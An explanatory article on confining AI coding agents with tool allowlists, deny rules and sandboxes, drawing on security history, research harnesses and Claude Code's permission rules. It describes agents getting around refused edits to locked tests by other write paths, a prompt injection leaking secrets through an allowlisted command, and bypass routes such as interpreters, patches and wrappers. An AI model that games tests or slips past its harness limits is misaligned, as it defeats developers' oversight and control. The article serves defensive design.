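# Confining AI coding agents with tool allowlists, denied commands and sandboxes

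## What a coding agent can do on a computer, and where limits can be placed

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The model itself can only take in and produce text. A second program, the harness, offers it tools, checks its requests and carries them out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists tools, sandboxes, permission boundaries and the execution loop among a harness's parts.

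The access that lets an agent fix a bug also lets it destroy a week's work. Blocking the harness's editing tool doesn't prevent this, because an agent can also change files with everyday commands. For example, applying a patch writes the changes listed in a text file into the source files. A hard reset in Git, the version-control program, returns tracked files to their state in a saved commit and discards any uncommitted changes to them. An interpreter such as Python runs whatever program the agent gives it, including one that changes files.

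### From model output to a running command

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define an agent by its loop: a model that acts for a person "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". One round goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task, the conversation so far and a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model produces text. Where the next step is an action, the text contains a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, for instance the shell tool and a command line.
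3. The harness reads the tool call, compares it with its permission rules, and then carries it out, refuses it or puts it to a person.
4. The harness adds the outcome to the conversation, whether that is a file's contents, an error message or a refusal, and starts again. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

Because a refusal comes back as text like any other result, the model can respond to it with a different request.

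Step 3 depends a lot on the tool. With an edit tool, the harness itself opens the file and writes to it, so it can identify exactly which file changes. With a shell command, the harness has the operating system start a new process, which then deals with the operating system directly while the harness mostly waits. The harness has the text of the command beforehand and the printed output afterwards, but it can't observe which files the process opens in between.

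On the usual desktop and server systems, a new process runs by default under the same account as the process that started it. The user starts the harness and the harness starts the command, so the command has all the user's rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, cannot distinguish a deletion by the agent from one that the user typed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding harness as a process that can open shells, rewrite directory trees and make network connections "under the operator's identity". Outside the project, that identity usually also gives access to other repositories on the disk, login keys and cloud credentials in the home directory, and the configuration files of the user's shell.

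### Why permission to run is usually permission to write

Computer security has long treated writing and executing as different privileges. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, sets them out in a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), and each column is an object, such as a file, a program or a device. The cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the object: READ or WRITE for data, EXECUTE for programs. In principle, then, one can let an agent execute the test suite without letting it write to anything.

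Once started, a program also becomes a subject and needs its own row of permissions. By default it gets the user's row, so permission to execute a program allows whatever that program can do with the user's rights. A program that prints the date can do almost nothing with those rights, while an interpreter can do everything the user could. Patch application and the hard reset fall in between because each makes one particular kind of change but can make it across a whole repository.

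UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides on Claude Code and Codex, says that rules on tools govern the tool calls, "not the processes they start". A rule that stops the agent's reading tool from opening a file therefore doesn't stop a shell command from opening it. Code the agent writes widens this gap, because an agent allowed to edit a test and run the test suite can run code that whoever configured the harness has never seen. Fu and colleagues treat such code (tests, temporary tools, small scripts) as a separate element of agent systems, alongside the model and the harness.

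A write path is any way the agent can change a file, such as the edit tool, a shell command, a script or a patch. An escape hatch is a permitted tool or command general enough to do what another restriction forbids. The clearest example is an interpreter, because an agent without the edit tool can still use it to change files.

Anderson wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that users with full programming capability have the most control over a system, and that restricting them to a query or transaction system reduces the threat without eliminating it. He thought a secure query system was feasible on the computers of the day, but only if users had access to nothing except its facilities and could not use those for general programming. A coding agent is close to the worst case by this standard because its purpose is general programming.

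### Where a limit can sit

Someone can try to stop an unwanted hard reset at six places. The harness enforces the limit at two of them, and a different party enforces it at each of the other four.

| Place | What it could look like for a hard reset | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A line in the project's instructions forbids hard resets | The model enforces it, to the extent that it follows the text |
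| The set of tools offered | The agent gets tools for reading and editing but no shell | The harness enforces it, since it has no tool with which to carry out the request |
| Rules on a call's arguments | A rule refuses shell commands with matching text | The harness enforces it, before it starts the command |
| The operating system | The process has read-only access to the repository | The kernel enforces it, whenever a process tries to change a file |
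| The agent's credentials | The agent's access token can read the team's shared copy of the code but not overwrite it | The server that receives the token enforces it |
| A person's approval | The harness shows the command and waits for an answer | The person enforces it, by reading the approval prompt and refusing |

A sandbox is a limit in the operating system on the file and network access of a process and everything it starts. Limits on credentials hold even when every control on the developer's own machine has failed, but they don't protect local files. The token in the table protects the team's copy but leaves the developer's uncommitted work exposed.

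UT Austin sorts these controls by what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. The distinction is useful because people tend to treat frequent prompts as if they limited the agent's access, but a prompt gives no protection if the person approves it without checking the request.

The model is the weakest place to enforce limits, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. Even if a monitor correctly denied unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker could look for the other 1%. No one can prove that a language model will always apply a policy, though this is sometimes possible with conventional software, and attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that make the model violate the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a provable defence built on a language model "challenging—perhaps impossible". Instructions are still useful, since an agent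 that has read "no hard resets" will presumably attempt fewer of them, but they aren't a guarantee.

### Allowlists, denylists and the least set of privileges

The two basic forms of permission rule are allowlists, which list permitted actions, and denylists, which list forbidden ones. The harness blocks actions missing from an allowlist and permits those missing from a denylist, though in either case it may refer them to a person instead. Many configurations use both.

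The classic argument for starting from an allowlist comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which held that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, with no access as the default. Their reason was that mistakes are then noticed sooner. A harmless command missing from an allowlist blocks the agent, and the developer notices within minutes, whereas a destructive command missing from a denylist goes unnoticed until the agent runs it. Hegelich and colleagues complain that coding agents routinely reverse this default by taking on the user's access to files, credentials and network at installation, with restrictions added later, if at all.

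Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the principle of least privilege its standard form: every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Anderson had required that a running program make only those references that are authorized for the user on whose behalf it runs. A coding agent with exactly its user's rights meets that requirement, but Anderson was trying to protect users from one another. Protecting a user from a program that runs on the user's own behalf requires giving the program fewer rights than the user has, which is why it matters that the principle covers programs as well as users.

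It is hard to say in advance how much narrower an agent's privileges should be. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app, which does a fixed set of things and can declare its permissions at installation. An agent's job is unknown until somebody types it. To comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for hosting code, an agent needs access to that page and permission to write in the comment box. If the next request is to summarize the issue, it no longer needs the write permission. The least set of privileges can therefore change with each request, and working it out automatically is risky when the conversation already contains text from strangers. A fixed allowlist for a project or a role is a compromise. It is looser than least privilege requires, but a person can write it down and check it.

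### Mistakes, injected instructions and overreach

How well a given limit works depends on where the harm comes from.

The simplest source of harm is a mistake, such as when the agent runs a hard reset to get back to a clean state and wipes out an afternoon of uncommitted edits. A denylist of commands known to be destructive is a reasonable defence here, because nothing pushes the agent to find another way of doing the same thing. The UT Austin slides show the instructor's own configuration, which lets every shell command run without a prompt except those that match about twenty deny rules. For the rest, he relies on his habits of committing and pushing his work and reviewing the changes. He tells students not to start with this setup.

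Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that the model reads as an instruction although its user did not give it. It introduces an adversary, who can study the rules and pick a command they miss. In one of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collect, a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets and send them out through a command that its allowlist let run without approval. An allowlist is therefore only as restrictive as the most general command on it. Hegelich and colleagues see this as the confused deputy problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a program draws authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart. For a coding agent, one source is the user and the other is whatever text it last retrieved.

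The remaining source is a model that exceeds its scope to finish the task. Suppose the user asks for a passing test suite, and the harness refuses an edit to a locked test file. The model receives the refusal as text, and its next request may try another way to write to the same file. No attacker is involved, and the step is hardly a mistake, since it serves the user's goal. The most important point for designing limits is that, as with injection, blocking one route can lead to an attempt on another. A rule against one command therefore gives much less protection here than it does against a mistake.

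Hegelich and colleagues argue that when an autonomous agent compromises a system, the decisive failure is in the architecture around the model, which made the compromise possible. They are presenting their own harness, so they have an interest in this view. It seems right as advice about what to fix first. The model's dispositions still matter, however, because a model that seldom tests its limits is also less likely to find a gap in them.

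### Confinement and the reference monitor

People often say they want to "confine" an agent. The word comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), where it had a narrower meaning. Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. He assumed designers already knew well enough how to stop the service from reading or changing anything else. But the service might still leak the customer's data to its owner through a file, the bill for its work, or even a pattern of load on the machine that another program could observe. Confinement meant closing all such channels, and Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 glossary still defines it that way.

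The meaning of "confinement" has since widened. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a university course outline, covers virtual machines and sandboxes as well as Lampson's leaks. With coding agents, the word generally covers any limit on what the agent may read, write, run or contact. The part that Lampson set aside as solved now gives developers the most trouble.

One of Lampson's rules applies directly to coding agents. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. A sandbox does this when it covers every process that a command starts, but a rule on the command's text cannot. Lampson also warned that a program that works unconfined may not work under confinement.

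For judging whether a control deserves trust, the best test is still Anderson's. His reference monitor is the idea that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what is authorized. A mechanism that puts the idea into practice has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can do away with the protection.
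- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, then those programs are themselves part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson tried this out on GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output the program called the supervisor, which acted on the user's behalf with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was considered the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson cited successful penetration exercises as evidence that the system could be tampered with.

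A harness that checks only the text of a command has a similar weakness to that memory check, because it doesn't observe what the resulting process does with the user's full rights. If the agent can also write to the file that holds the harness's rules, the harness fails on tampering too. A sandbox does far better on invocation, because the kernel applies the limit whenever any program tries to open a file. It does badly on size, since a modern kernel has millions of lines of code, many times what Anderson already thought too large. No control on an ordinary developer's machine meets the size requirement as he meant it, and people trust the kernel because it has been used for a long time and reviewed by many people, not because it has been proved correct.

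## Why research harnesses block patches, resets and interpreters

One way to limit what an agent can change is to give it a read-only shell and accept changes through only one other route. *FailureMem* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program-repair system built along these lines. It takes a bug report, often with screenshots of a faulty web page, and produces a patch to the project's source code.

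### A shell for looking around

FailureMem works in three phases. The model first picks out the files likely to contain the bug, then the relevant classes and functions within them, each in a single pass without tools. Only the last phase, patch generation, runs as an agent loop. In this phase the model can zoom in on screenshots, and it can use a shell to inspect the repository when the code it already has isn't enough.

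Ma and colleagues want this shell access to be "strictly read-only". The harness starts each command as a separate process in the repository's top directory, and before it does so it checks the command's text:

- It refuses commands that delete, move, copy or create files, or that change their permissions.
- It refuses six Git commands that change the repository's state: reset, checkout, clean, merge, rebase and push.
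- It refuses network tools, package managers, and commands that stop processes or raise the user's privileges.
- It refuses output redirection, which sends a command's output into a file. It accepts pipes, which pass the output to another command, provided that the receiving command can't write.
- It refuses command substitution, which runs one command inside another, and background processes. The reason given is to prevent privilege escalation and uncontrolled process spawning.
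- It refuses in-place editing with `sed`, a text-processing program, but lets the agent use `sed` to extract text.

If a line holds several commands separated by semicolons, the harness checks each one. It also has some limits unrelated to file writes: it blocks changes of directory because they wouldn't last until the next command, stops any command after 120 seconds, and cuts the output at 300 lines or 50 KB so that it doesn't fill the model's context.

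The remaining commands read, search, list and sort, which Ma and colleagues consider enough to navigate an unfamiliar codebase. Pairing a read-only shell with a patch-generating agent forces all changes to go through the generated patch, though they don't state this as a principle.

Ma and colleagues tested the shell on SWE-bench Multimodal, a benchmark of real bug reports from JavaScript projects. With GPT-5.1, adding the shell to a basic workflow raised the share of resolved issues from 28.6% to 30.2%, or about eight more of the 517 issues in their results. The full system, which adds the screenshot tools and a memory of past failures, reached 33.1%. They attribute the shell's gain to the agent checking that files and dependencies exist before it writes a patch that relies on them. The experiment shows that a restricted shell is better than none, but it had no run with an unrestricted shell,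 so it can't show what the restrictions prevent or how much they hinder the agent.

The published rules block hard resets but not patch application or interpreters, and Ma and colleagues mention that the agent can run scripts to reproduce a bug. The design therefore aims to be "strictly read-only", but the rules don't guarantee it. Ma and colleagues also call the environment sandboxed, but all the write restrictions they describe apply to the text of the command, not to the process it starts.

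### The case for a single write path

A rule that keeps the edit tool out of a project's test directory doesn't protect the tests if the agent can also apply patches from the shell, where nothing checks the path. Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked means that every way of changing the tests has to be checked.

A harness can control file changes by checking every way of making them or by allowing only one. Checking every way is very hard in a shell, because the harness would have to work out from each command line which files the resulting process will write. If the agent can change files only by submitting a patch, the harness can compare paths with the rules, log the changes and show them to a person, all in one place.

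A single write path also makes the record complete. When an agent changes its environment from the shell, the fix it tested may depend on something missing from its patch. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) found examples of this in a benchmark where agents upgrade vulnerable software packages in real projects. Some of Claude Code's fixes worked in its own session but failed in a clean installation, in one case because the agent had used a special installation option without saving it in the project. Thirty of Claude Code's attempts failed the strict installation check, and 19 of those passed every other check. However, 28 of the 30 came from one project, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

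A read-only shell prevents a lot of ordinary programming work, because that work involves commands that write files. FailureMem's agent can't install a package, and if its rules fully worked as intended, it couldn't run a code formatter or a build that writes output files either. These limits are tolerable in a system that only produces a patch, which the benchmark tests afterwards. They would make VulnBump's tasks impossible, because its agent has to run the package manager, compile the project and run its tests.

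Pasiunaite and colleagues let their agents write whatever they like in a disposable copy of the repository and check the resulting files afterwards. A verifier does this in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own file system, so that nothing the agent left outside the repository can affect the result. A developer can do something similar by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing the differences before merging them. This approach controls what leaves the copy instead of individual writes, and it probably works better when the agent has to build and test.

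### Applying a patch

A patch lists the lines to remove from and add to each file, usually with a few unchanged lines around them so that the program applying it can find the right place. The `git apply` command makes those changes in the working files. According to Git's documentation, it creates no commit and doesn't need a Git repository. By default, it changes nothing if any part of the patch doesn't fit.

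By default, `git apply` rejects a patch that reaches outside the working area. Its documentation calls such a patch "a mistake (or a mischief)". This default protects the rest of the disk, but a patch can still change protected files inside the repository, such as a locked test or the agent's own settings file.

Applying a patch rarely destroys much, because the last commit still holds the earlier version of any file it contains, and `git apply` can reverse the same patch. The bigger danger is that a change goes unnoticed, since `git apply` doesn't create a commit. Blocking the whole command has a small drawback, because it also blocks the harmless option that only tests whether a patch would apply.

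### The hard reset

Git manages three versions of a project: the last commit on the current branch, the index (which holds what will go into the next commit), and the working files that the developer edits. Adding a file to the index is called staging. A reset to an earlier commit returns one, two or all three versions to that commit, depending on the mode.

| Mode of `git reset` | Moves the branch | Overwrites the index | Overwrites the working files |
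|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed (the default) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's online book, describes `--hard` as the only dangerous mode of `git reset` and one of the very few cases in which Git destroys data. How much work a developer loses depends on how much of it Git had already recorded.

Committed work is recoverable for a while after a hard reset. According to Git's documentation, Git saves the branch's old position as ORIG_HEAD before the reset. The old position is also in the reflog, a log of where each branch has pointed in the local repository. Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days by default, or 30 days if they are no longer reachable from the branch's current tip. The 30-day limit normally applies to commits that a hard reset has dropped from a branch.

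`git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. It overwrites the files without checking for local changes, and the reflog can't restore the edits because it only points to commits.

**Staged but uncommitted files** are partly recoverable after a hard reset. Gingold (2016) described on Git's mailing list how he had staged a large set of code and data in a new repository, changed his mind about the data and run a hard reset. He recovered the files' contents but not their names or folders. The folder names recorded the experimental conditions, so the contents alone weren't much use.

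Untracked files, which are in neither the last commit nor the index, mostly survive a hard reset. Git's current documentation warns that the reset may overwrite them, and an earlier version said that untracked files in the way of tracked ones are "simply deleted". A hard reset does remove a newly staged file, because the file then counts as tracked. Dale, in *Git reset --hard with staged changes*, another message to the mailing list, worked out from Git's behaviour that a tracked file is any file in the base commit or the index.

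An agent is probably most likely to run `git reset --hard` without naming a commit. This resets to the latest commit, so the branch stays where it is, but uncommitted work is lost and the reflog can't recover it. The command is also a normal part of using Git, and the official documentation uses it to clean up after a merge with too many conflicts. A model that has learned from examples like this may well do the same after its own failed attempt, without considering that some of the uncommitted edits belong to the user.

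A harness doesn't have to refuse every reset to protect local changes. The soft and mixed modes leave the working files alone, and `--keep` aborts if it would overwrite local changes. FailureMem's rule against all resets is simpler, and it suits a shell that isn't supposed to change anything. The rule against `git checkout` has a similar justification. Git avoids overwriting local changes when the command is used to switch branches, but when it is given a file path, Git replaces that file without checking for local changes.

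### Starting an interpreter

A Git reset always does the same job, so Git's documentation can specify what it overwrites, but an interpreter's effect depends entirely on the program it runs. A harness can't reliably determine which files a program will change by inspecting it first, because computability theory rules out a checker that gets this right for every program.

A rule that checks only a command's text can do little more than block the interpreter or let it run. Blocking it closes one obvious way to write files, but may also prevent the agent from running the project's tests if they are written in Python. If the interpreter is allowed, any limit on what it writes has to come from somewhere else, such as a sandbox around the process.

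SWE-agent, a coding harness that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues published in 2024, blocked a list of interactive programs, along with interpreters started without a script. These early blocks had more to do with preventing hung sessions than with security, and they weren't introduced to stop agents from writing files. A bare interpreter waits for input while the harness waits for it to finish, so the session stalls. Interpreters could still run scripts, which normally finish by themselves.

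Blocking an interpreter that has nothing to run, while allowing one that has been given a program, makes sense as a way to avoid hanging but would be a strange security rule. Anyone who copies such a list into a new configuration should know which problem it solved. A time limit like FailureMem's 120 seconds deals with hanging more directly, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a limit on writing files.

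### Keeping the answer out of reach

Benchmarks also restrict agents to keep their results valid. VulnBump has 307 upgrade tasks from 43 public repositories, each frozen at a commit with known vulnerabilities. The project's later history often contains the upgrade the agent is supposed to work out. An agent that could read this history might copy the answer, and its score would then measure how well it searches rather than how well it upgrades dependencies.

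Pasiunaite and colleagues used several controls against this:

- The agent's copy of the repository holds a single commit, with no tags and no link back to the original.
- The container blocks GitHub and several sites that mirror its files.
- Claude Code has deny rules for the same sites on its web-fetching tool, and the container doesn't include GitHub's command-line program.
- When Claude Code has to work without data from Snyk, the security company behind the benchmark, the container blocks Snyk's sites as well.

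The host block and the deny rules overlap, but only the host block covers commands the agent runs in the shell. Two of the projects need GitHub during setup, so Pasiunaite and colleagues exempted them from the host block and relied on the deny rules alone. In those two projects, the agent can use the shell to get around the deny rules, just as it can get around a path check on the edit tool when the shell is open.

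None of these controls concerns patches, resets or interpreters. Claude Code ran without approval prompts and had its usual tools, including a shell, as well as the language runtimes that the tasks required. It ran as an ordinary user in a container whose file system was read-only except for the repository and a scratch directory, so a patch or a Python program could change anything in those two places but nothing outside them. A hard reset could destroy only the agent's own work on the task, because every attempt started from a fresh copy of the repository.

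The controls on what agents could look up were weaker than those on what they could write. Pasiunaite and colleagues acknowledge that the host blocks are incomplete and that some services the agents legitimately need could also reveal later versions of a project. They didn't keep Claude Code's transcripts, so nobody can check whether an agent found an answer this way or estimate how often the blocks failed.

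Any leaked answers would probably have helped mainly Claude Code, because Snyk's own agent has no web tool. Yet Claude Code did worse, passing 77.5% of the tasks with Snyk's scan results and 59.6% without them, compared with 90.2% for Snyk's agent. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although a company's comparison of its own product with a competitor's deserves some caution for other reasons.

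A harness also can't block answers the model learned in training. Forty of the 43 repositories are frozen at commits that predate the model's training cutoff, so the later fixes may be in its training data even if the harness removes the history from disk.

### Subtracting from a general permission

System administrators ran into the trouble with denylists long before coding agents existed. On Unix systems, the `sudo` program lets a user run commands with the rights of another account, usually the administrator's. Its configuration can allow all commands except those marked with an exclamation mark. A version of the `sudo` manual included in a patch from CentOS, a Linux distribution, warns that using this to allow "all but a few" commands "rarely works as intended".

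The manual also warns about permitted programs that can start a shell, because the user can then run other commands from that shell. FailureMem's list of refused commands resembles the arrangement in the first warning, with the agent in place of the user. The second warning applies to any interpreter a harness lets an agent run, because the agent can write a program that starts other programs.

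## How Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules work

Claude Code lets a developer combine an allowlist and a denylist with a third list of "ask" rules. An allow rule lets a tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness prompt a person for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call.

A rule consists of a tool's name, usually followed by a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm test *)` covers commands that begin with `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests. The asterisk stands for any text. Developers keep the rules in settings files and can share them through version control. As Anthropic points out, the harness enforces the rules, not the model.

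If no rule matches a tool call, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs most shell commands.

### One command, step by step

Suppose the model requests `git status && timeout 60 npm test`, which lists the changed files and then runs the tests with a limit of one minute. The project has an allow rule for `npm test *`. Claude Code handles the request like this:

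1. It splits the line at `&&` into `git status` and `timeout 60 npm test`. Semicolons, pipes, line breaks and a few other operators also count as separators.
2. It strips known wrappers, which are programs that only start another program. Here it removes `timeout 60` and keeps `npm test`. The list of wrappers is built in, and users can't change it.
3. It compares each part with the deny rules. A single match is enough to refuse the whole line.
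4. It compares each part with the ask rules. A single match is enough for a prompt.
5. It checks that every part has permission. The allow rule covers `npm test`, and `git status` belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands that need no rule.

The line passes all five steps, so it runs without a prompt.

Claude Code splits a line into separate commands so that an allow rule for one doesn't approve another. For deny and ask rules, it also checks commands inside loops, subshells and command substitutions. FailureMem's harness doesn't need to check inside command substitutions because it refuses them.

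Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific the rules are. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command of Amazon's cloud tool, even if an allow rule covers `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Similarly, if a command matches an ask rule, Claude Code prompts the user even when a narrower allow rule also matches.

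Deny rules override allow rules, so a developer who wants to permit soft resets but not hard ones can't deny `git reset *` and then allow `git reset --soft *`. The deny rule has to be narrower, such as `git reset --hard *`. This is less convenient than letting the more specific rule win, but it makes the rules easier to review because a reviewer doesn't have to search the allow rules for exceptions to a deny rule.

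Rules on files can have exceptions, but only inside the deny list. A deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts matching paths from the patterns listed before it. The exemption applies only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't exempt a file from the user's own rules.

Some development tools set up an environment and then run whatever command follows. Claude Code doesn't strip these wrappers before matching rules, so a wildcard allow rule for one approves every command the agent puts after it. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command. For a few other programs, such as `watch`, which runs a command repeatedly, Claude Code ignores wildcard allow rules and prompts anyway.

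### Commands that need no rule

The read-only set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and read-only forms of Git commands. A developer can't remove a command from the set, but can add an ask or deny rule for it.

Claude Code has a list of read-only commands that it runs without asking, and it prompts the user before running anything else. FailureMem's harness instead blocks a list of commands that write and runs the rest. Since no such list can be complete, Claude Code's default is much safer, because an unlisted command leads to a prompt instead of running straight away.

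Some commands are read-only in some forms but not in others. `find` normally lists files but can also delete them or run other programs, so Claude Code prompts the user when a `find` command contains such an action. It also prompts when a command that has options for writing contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with file names after the check, and the result could include one of those options. It prompts as well when a single line changes to another directory and runs Git there, because Git may run scripts stored in that directory.

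Redirecting output, as in `ls > files.txt`, also turns a reading command into a writing one. FailureMem refuses this, while Claude Code treats the target as if the model had asked to edit that file. It checks the target against three things:

- the allow and deny rules for the Edit tool
- the protected paths, which are files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings, that get extra protection
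- the session's working directories, meaning the directory where the session started and any that the user has added.

An allow rule for a command does not cover the file that a redirect writes to. Claude Code checks that file against the same path rules as the edit tool. Version 2.1.257 extended the check to files that a command reads through a redirect, and version 2.1.269 extended it to files written by `tee`, a program that copies its input to a file. The same rules therefore give less protection on older versions.

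These checks only work if the harness can parse the command. If it can't, a person has to approve the command, even if it is read-only. Commands longer than 10,000 characters require approval for this reason. A line that ends in `&&` with nothing after it is also treated as unparseable, so an allow rule that matches the part before the `&&` won't approve it.

A person can still approve the command, so this doesn't quite fail closed. Relying on a person is also awkward here, because a command the harness can't parse is probably hard to judge by eye.

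### Denying a tool and denying a pattern

A deny rule that contains only a tool's name removes that tool from the model's context. For example, `Bash` removes the shell tool, as does the equivalent rule `Bash(*)`. A narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the tool in place, but the harness refuses calls that match the pattern.

Removing the shell tool is a much stronger control than blocking commands by their wording, because the agent then can't run a shell command however it is worded. But the agent also can't run the test suite, the build or any other harmless command that needs the shell. Removal therefore suits an agent that comments on code, but not one that has to fix a failing build.

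A bare deny rule covers only the tool it names. Claude Code has separate Bash and PowerShell tools, each with its own rules, so a developer who wants no shell access should deny both. Deny rules also accept wildcards in tool names, so `mcp__*` removes every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of adding outside tools to a model.

If a user adds a bare deny rule during a session, the rule blocks the tool starting with the model's next tool call, even though the model may already have the tool's description.

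Rules on files are easy to get wrong without noticing:

- Claude Code checks changes to files against `Edit` rules. A deny rule for `Write(docs/**)` looks sensible but doesn't protect the directory. The correct form is `Edit(docs/**)`.
- A single slash at the start of a path doesn't mean the top of the file system. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder next to those settings, not the `secrets` folder of a project.

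The harness warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names an unrecognized tool, but it doesn't warn about a valid rule that protects the wrong folder. A simple way to test a rule is to ask the agent to perform the forbidden action on an unimportant file and see whether the harness blocks it.

### Where the matching favours refusal

In several situations, Claude Code requires more evidence to apply an allow rule than a deny rule.

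| Situation | When an allow rule applies | When a deny rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands on one line | Every command has permission | Any command matches |
| A variable set in front of a command | The variable is on a built-in list of safe ones | The command matches, whatever the variable |
| A symbolic link | The requested path and the file it leads to both match | Either one matches |
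| A single folder name, such as `src/**` | The folder is directly inside the current directory | The folder is at any depth below it |
| A wildcard in a tool's name | The rule names one particular outside server | The wildcard can be anywhere |

The second row concerns environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. For example, `NODE_ENV=test npm test` sets one for a single command. Some variables change what a program does, so an allow rule for a command shouldn't cover that command with every possible variable set. A deny rule must cover all of these variants, because otherwise putting a harmless variable in front of a forbidden command would bypass the rule.

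A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file. In Anthropic's example, a link inside a project points to the user's private login key. The user has allowed reading in the project but denied it in the folder that holds the key. Claude Code blocks reading through the link because its target matches the deny rule. The editing tools are stricter and won't write to a path that is itself a link. The model has to name the real file instead, which the harness can then check.

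The cost of these choices is mostly extra prompts and some refusals of harmless commands, which a developer soon notices.

### A small rule set at work

The settings below let an agent run a JavaScript project's tests. They make it ask before running `git clean`, which deletes untracked files. They also block it from doing hard resets, applying patches and running three interpreter commands.

```json
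{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git reset --hard *)",
      "Bash(git apply *)",
      "Bash(node *)",
      "Bash(python *)",
      "Bash(python3 *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Covering both `python` and `python3` takes two rules because the space before the asterisk in `python *` is part of the pattern. That rule matches `python` on its own or followed by a space, but not `python3`.

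Here is what happens to eight ordinary commands in Manual mode:

| Command | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Runs | The variable is on the safe list, and the rest matches the allow rule |
| `git log --oneline` | Runs | It belongs to the read-only set |
| `npm test && git clean -fd` | Asks | The second part matches the ask rule |
| `npm test > ~/results.txt` | Asks | The allow rule doesn't cover the target, and targets that start with `~` need approval |
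| `git reset --soft HEAD~1` | Asks | No rule matches, and the command isn't read-only |
| `git reset --hard` | Refused | It matches a deny rule, since a final asterisk after a space also covers the bare command |
| `git apply --check fix.patch` | Refused | It matches a deny rule, although this option only tests the patch |
| `python3 scripts/report.py` | Refused | It matches a deny rule, whatever the script does |

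The simple deny rule `git apply *` also blocks `git apply --check`, which only tests whether a patch would apply. Adding an allow rule for `git apply --check` wouldn't help, because Claude Code checks deny rules first. The developer could move `git apply *` to the ask list, but would then have to answer a prompt for every patch.

The deny rule for `node` doesn't stop `npm test`, even though the tests run in Node. The harness checks the command line, and npm starts Node afterwards as a separate process. If the deny rule blocked that process too, the allow rule for `npm test` would be useless. Because it doesn't, any test the agent has written can use Node.

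Claude Code can gain new allow rules as a developer uses it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, approvals for shell commands can become permanent for a project, while approvals for file edits last until the session ends. If the developer approves the soft reset and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule in a local settings file. For a compound command, it can save up to five rules, one for each part that needs approval. So the file that a team reviewed may not show everything its agents can do without asking. The `/permissions` command lists all the rules and the file each one comes from.

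Saved approvals can't override the ask and deny lists. Even with an allow rule for every form of `git reset`, hard resets would stay blocked, and Claude Code would still ask before running `git clean`, whatever approvals were saved.

### The same rules in other modes

The three "Asks" outcomes depend on the permission mode. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the user, so the agent can run only what the allow rules, the read-only set or a hook (a program that checks tool calls) approve in advance. This is useful for automated jobs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt.

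In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips its ordinary prompts, so the soft reset runs. Deny rules still block commands and, according to Anthropic, ask rules still require confirmation.

Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` mode. An allow rule approves calls in advance but doesn't remove other tools. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same harness, gives the example of an allow list that contains only the file-reading tool. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the harness approves the shell and editing tools as well.

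The same settings file therefore works as a strict allowlist in `dontAsk` mode and as little more than a denylist in `bypassPermissions` mode. Someone who reviews only the file can't tell how much it restricts the agent.

In auto mode, a classifier makes many of the decisions the user would otherwise make. According to Anthropic, the harness still evaluates deny and ask rules before it consults the classifier.

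### What matching the text leaves out

Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes, and "isn't a security boundary around the program". If the same program is started by a command that the rule doesn't match, only the other rules and the permission mode apply.

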